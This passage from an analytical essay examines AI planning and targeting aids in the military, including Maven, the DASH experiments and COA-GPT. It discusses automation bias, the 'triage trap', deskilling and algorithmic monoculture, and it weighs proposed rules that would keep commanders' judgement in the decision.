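The best-known system in use is the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of data on a digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and names the data company Palantir as the main contractor. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use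 Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO announced in August that its own version was fully operational (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026).

DefenseScoop (2026) describes a demonstration of Maven by a Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley. A few clicks turned an object on the map into a "detection", which then moved through a workflow to proposed courses of action and the choice of the best asset to strike the target. The demonstration can show that Maven has this feature, but not how often officers use it, how many proposals they look at or which options the software never proposes.

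The US Air Force has published some numbers from DASH, a series of experiments in which software teams had two weeks to build planning tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives figures for the second round, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third.

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
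| Second round, plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| Third round, time taken | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Third round, plans that would work | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The speed advantage is so large that details of the method hardly matter. The 97% figure needs more careful interpretation because it compares the best of several tools with typical human planners. Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that "at least one" of the AI tools made fewer errors than people did. Richards and Arrington add that the company behind the winning tool had cleaned and translated the data before the software received the problem. Henley doesn't say how many plans the evaluators rated, or whether they knew which ones came from AI.

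The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people in the second round, while Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. Both can be true if the human planners also made mistakes, and in the third round more than half of the human planners' plans failed. A tired officer could easily miss the AI's errors, which Claude described as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

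COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich's assistant, gives a language model (the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo) the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine. The model writes one or more plans, and a commander can choose one and ask for changes in ordinary language.

Researchers tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. Plans gained points for crossing the bridges and destroying enemies, and lost points for retreats and casualties. After human feedback, the best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert on average. COA-GPT also lost more units than the expert, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start while the expert could react throughout the battle. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, apart from one aircraft patrol.

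Goecks and Waytowich conclude that working with COA-GPT lets people explore "a broader range of operational possibilities", but their experiment didn't measure whether commanders who use it consider more alternatives. They prompted COA-GPT for a single course of action each time and gave the same two instructions as human feedback on every plan. The test is reasonable evidence that a language model in 2024 could write a workable plan for a simple battle.

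### The case for an option generator

French and Lindsay start from the flight-simulator experiments, in which people obeyed a computer even when accurate gauges contradicted it. If people trust machines that much, they argue, people will treat a system that presents one course of action as an authority, and the person who approves that action is hardly deciding anything. It also becomes unclear who is responsible. If a system offers troops a single target and innocent people die, the blame could fall on the manufacturer, the programmers, a technician or the troops, and perhaps nobody would answer for it.

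French and Lindsay add an argument about character from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Aristotle held that people become virtuous through habit, and many armed forces teach ethics as a set of virtues to practise. A soldier who watches a machine make the hard choices gets no practice and may lose ethical judgement, a loss known as *moral deskilling*. French and Lindsay compare this judgement to celestial navigation, which the US Naval Academy dropped from its requirements and later restored. Officers who can navigate by the stars have a backup if satellite navigation fails, and they can also notice when it is wrong. Similarly, a soldier out of practice at weighing lives against objectives may not notice that an AI's proposal is unethical.

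This is plausible but rests on analogy. French and Lindsay offer no measurements of moral skill before and after people start using AI, and the evidence is unsettled even for colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find.

They propose that AI generate options and leave the choice to people. Stress can cause tunnel vision and make people think they have only two options when they have more. Soldiers who believe they must storm a house or withdraw, for example, may not think of surrounding it and waiting. A system that always showed several courses of action, with arguments for and against each, could bring such alternatives to their attention.

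French and Lindsay also want AI to supply facts that people under stress overlook. They discuss Haditha, Iraq, where US marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. According to an analysis they cite, the marines had just lost a comrade to a bomb and didn't register that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons. An AI might have reported that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load, or reminded the marines that the rules prohibited firing. They also point to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a second voice asking "Are you sure we should be doing this?" could lead people to stop obeying a bad authority.

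Research on unaided people supports the idea that people have a lot to gain from a good list of options. The Oklahoma students missed most of the good ways to ease a parking shortage, even though they had no time limit and were not under fire.

But neutral wording doesn't remove automation bias. If soldiers get used to a system that flags likely civilians, they may take the lack of an alert to mean that none are present, which would be an omission error. The deskilling argument also applies to French and Lindsay's proposal. It would keep officers in practice at choosing between options, but if people lose the skills that a machine exercises for them, officers whose software always supplies the options will get worse at thinking of their own.

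### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a screen full of buildings and heat signatures on which an AI highlights one building. In ordinary automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has already discarded the other targets, so the commander can only approve the one that is left.

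Telling the commander to be sceptical would help with automation bias but not, according to Talbert, when an AI has filtered the options, because a commander who rejects the highlighted building still doesn't know what the alternatives were. Rules about who has authority to decide don't help either, since they assume that the decision-maker can see the options. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has published a similar argument that when an AI ranks and frames the information, it partly determines the decision, even if a person formally makes it.

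The triage trap is close to an omission error, except that a commander may have nothing like the simulator students' gauges to check.

Talbert uses a training exercise to illustrate this, rather than to prove it. An AI was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a team playing the enemy when a man in a simple disguise slipped out of a side exit with his head down. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked others higher. An analyst found the man only because a later cue suggested he had left, so the analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The story also suggests keeping what an AI filters out, since the analyst could correct the mistake only because the footage was still available.

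Talbert's other main example is Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. Press reports, which Talbert calls politically contested, describe operators who spent little time reviewing the targets it proposed. Even if the reports are accurate, the short reviews could reflect ordinary over-reliance rather than a triage trap. To show a triage trap, one would need to know which targets or peaceful alternatives the system had left out.

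COA-GPT's test contains a clearer example, although Goecks and Waytowich don't discuss it as one. The instructions required the model to give every unit one of two commands: advance while attacking any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. There was no command to wait or stay in reserve. The human expert had the same restriction, so the comparison was fair within the game. But if an officer asked such a system for a hundred plans, all of them would be attacks, and nothing on the screen would show that a programmer had excluded the other options.

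Human staffs also filter options. They drop plans that seem hopeless, forget others and usually recommend one, so commanders have never seen every option. An AI filter does harm if it discards better options than the staff would have discarded, or if it is harder to question. An officer can ask a colleague why nobody considered a southern route, but would find it harder to get that answer from a ranking system that a contractor designed two years earlier.

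Talbert may also be too pessimistic about doubt. Doubting that the highlighted building is the right target won't reveal another one, but people who suspect the list is incomplete might start searching. A warning of that kind helped people in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's research think of more objectives. A general warning about automation bias doesn't tell people to question whether the list is complete.

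### Editing a draft instead of writing one

Even a planning tool that hides nothing can narrow the options officers consider, if they correct its plans instead of inventing their own. William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College raise this worry in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An Army division's operations officer told them that short-handed staffs in a crisis often find it easier "to edit than create". Barry and Wilcox grant that improving a plan that is 70% finished may take some creativity, but they expect exhausted staffs to accept it with few changes.

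The officers in the DASH experiment describe a similar starting point. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "80% solutions", a good foundation to build on, and that this increased her trust in the tools. That trust may well have been deserved, but improving the last fifth of a plan doesn't involve asking whether it was the right kind of plan.

Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that AI can produce a plan so clear and complete that it hides the hard choices somebody still has to make. In Denzel's view, headquarters now most lack the willingness to say no.

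Experiments on story-writing give some support to Barry and Wilcox's claim but also limit it. People usually accepted an AI's rewrite of their idea unchanged, but in Li and colleagues' chains, people who revised AI drafts made the stories more varied. Editing can therefore restore variety if the editor is willing to make large changes to the draft, though these writers weren't working under the pressure of combat.

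Barry and Wilcox also believe that generative AI will suppress new ideas because its makers train it on existing knowledge. This claim is too strong because the story-writing experiments found that one AI's ideas tend to resemble each other, not that they lack creativity. Barry and Wilcox cite the survey of knowledge workers as evidence that people think less, but the survey was done only once, so it can't show a decline.

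Emelia Probasco, a co-author of the Georgetown report on Aegis and Patriot, wrote about the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) describes the article as examining how AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment, particularly as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Training matters because junior officers first learn to make plans there. An officer who has only ever edited AI-generated plans would never have learned that skill (never-skilling), rather than having lost it (deskilling).

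Smaller staffs could make the loss worse. Richards and Arrington want AI to do much of the work of producing information, so that headquarters can be smaller and harder for an enemy to find. They warn that a small staff has less redundancy if it loses people or its network. It also has fewer people to think of different plans.

### Do longer lists give commanders more choice?

The U.S. Department of War says that in DASH's second round, machines generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Other counts are far lower. The figures Claude gave reporters work out to about three times as many plans. The Royal Australian Air Force also reports three times as many solutions from one DASH experiment, and twice as many problems addressed. If it counted total solutions, there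 were only one and a half times as many per problem.

All of these numbers are counts of options that software produced, not options that a commander considered. Nobody can consider 300 options in a battle; reading them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. If 70% of them would work, which was one tool's rate before a possible adjustment, 90 would not.

Many of the 300 options may hardly differ, because the task was to match weapons to targets, and ten aircraft, six weapons and five routes are enough to make 300 combinations. All of the options are ways to destroy the target rather than disable it, isolate it or leave it alone.

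The software that generates a list that long will usually have to shorten it too, so an option generator tends to become a triage system as it produces more options. If it writes 300 plans and shows the top three, the commander gets the several options that French and Lindsay ask for, but also the problem that Talbert describes.

Showing three plans instead of one may not widen people's thinking much either. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to five AI ideas made stories about as alike as access to one. Fixation could similarly narrow the thinking of a staff that reads three plans from one model. A designer could also satisfy a rule against single options by adding two bad plans that make the favourite look better. Staffs could do this long before they had AI, which is one reason to require that each plan be workable as well as different.

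The list might also omit the same thing every time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this risk *algorithmic monoculture*, in which a force whose members all rely on shared models loses the different ways of thinking that would let somebody notice what those models miss. Suppose ten headquarters face similar problems, and each has a 40% chance of overlooking the best approach. If they overlook it independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If they share a model and overlook the best approach exactly when the model omits it, the chance that all ten do so is 40%.

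An enemy can exploit what an AI system ignores. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons, and one side lost about half its force. People also fall for decoys, but an enemy who learns what one shared system ignores can use the same trick wherever that system is used.

### Who should list the options first?

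A staff could write down its own options before it opens the AI's list. Suppose that officers working alone would think of plans A, B and C, and that the AI offers A, B, D, E and F. If the officers go first, the commander can choose from six plans. If the AI goes first and its list stops them from thinking of C, there are five. The order matters only if the officers would think of a plan that the AI leaves out, and seeing the AI's list first would keep them from thinking of it.

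Officers who plan before consulting the AI therefore probably add only a few plans, but those are exactly the ones a shared model would miss. Planning first also keeps officers in practice and leaves a record of what they can do unaided, which researchers studying deskilling badly need.

Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, answering before seeing the advice made people more likely to accept wrong advice. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, AI users still wrote similar stories after planning alone for a few minutes. But both experiments measured people's final answers or stories. A staff's written list remains even if the officers come to prefer the machine's plan, so the commander can still see option C and ask about it.

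The obvious drawback is time, since people needed 16 to 19 minutes to produce their plans in the DASH experiments. A headquarters planning for next week has that much time, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile. In situations between these extremes, officers could take two minutes to name broad approaches, such as attacking from the north, cutting off supplies or waiting, and leave the details to the software. That order should suit them, since Gettys found that people move more easily from general strategies to specific actions than the reverse.

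Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staffs. That headquarters would be a good place to test whether AI narrows the options planners consider. Researchers could randomly assign teams to plan without AI, to start from the AI's list, or to write their own list before seeing the AI's. They would count the workable, clearly different plans each team discussed, not just those it received. If they deliberately left one good plan out of the AI's list, they could also see how often each kind of team found it.

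### What rules would require

The most prominent international text on the subject is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and dozens of other states have endorsed. It asks governments to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Similar training reduced only commission errors among the students in Skitka's study, so it seems unlikely to help with options the AI never shows.

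Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Doctrine would then bind the people who design and buy the software as well as those who use it. Talbert would apply the requirement to deliberate strikes, where mistakes can escalate a conflict, and relax it for missile defence.

This rule goes further than French and Lindsay's ban on single options because it requires a rival hypothesis about the facts. Whether a building is a command post or a clinic changes the decision to bomb it, whereas three ways of bombing a command post all lead to the same decision. The rule would still depend on the system to produce the rival hypothesis. If nothing in its data suggests a clinic, the system will satisfy the rule by showing some weaker alternative.

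Talbert proposes further safeguards for the moment of decision. The person who finds a target should not be the one who approves the strike, and whoever approves it should explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert would also hide the AI's confidence until the analyst has recorded a judgement. But the analyst would still see the recommendation first, so the judgement wouldn't be independent, and hiding the confidence would remove a cue that can sometimes help people spot wrong advice.

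Barry and Wilcox would divide the work by task. They would let software calculate how long a brigade needs to reach its positions and how much fuel it will use, provided that the same inputs always give the same answer. These calculations would take a talented planner several hours, and people can check them for errors. Barry and Wilcox would probably not let planning teams, whose job is to think of something new, use purely generative tools to write courses of action.

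That division would protect officers' practice, but it would also withhold the longer list from the people it would help most. Requiring planners to record their own approaches before they open the tool would have smaller drawbacks. An inspector could check whether they had done so, whereas compliance with a rule to stay sceptical is hard to check.
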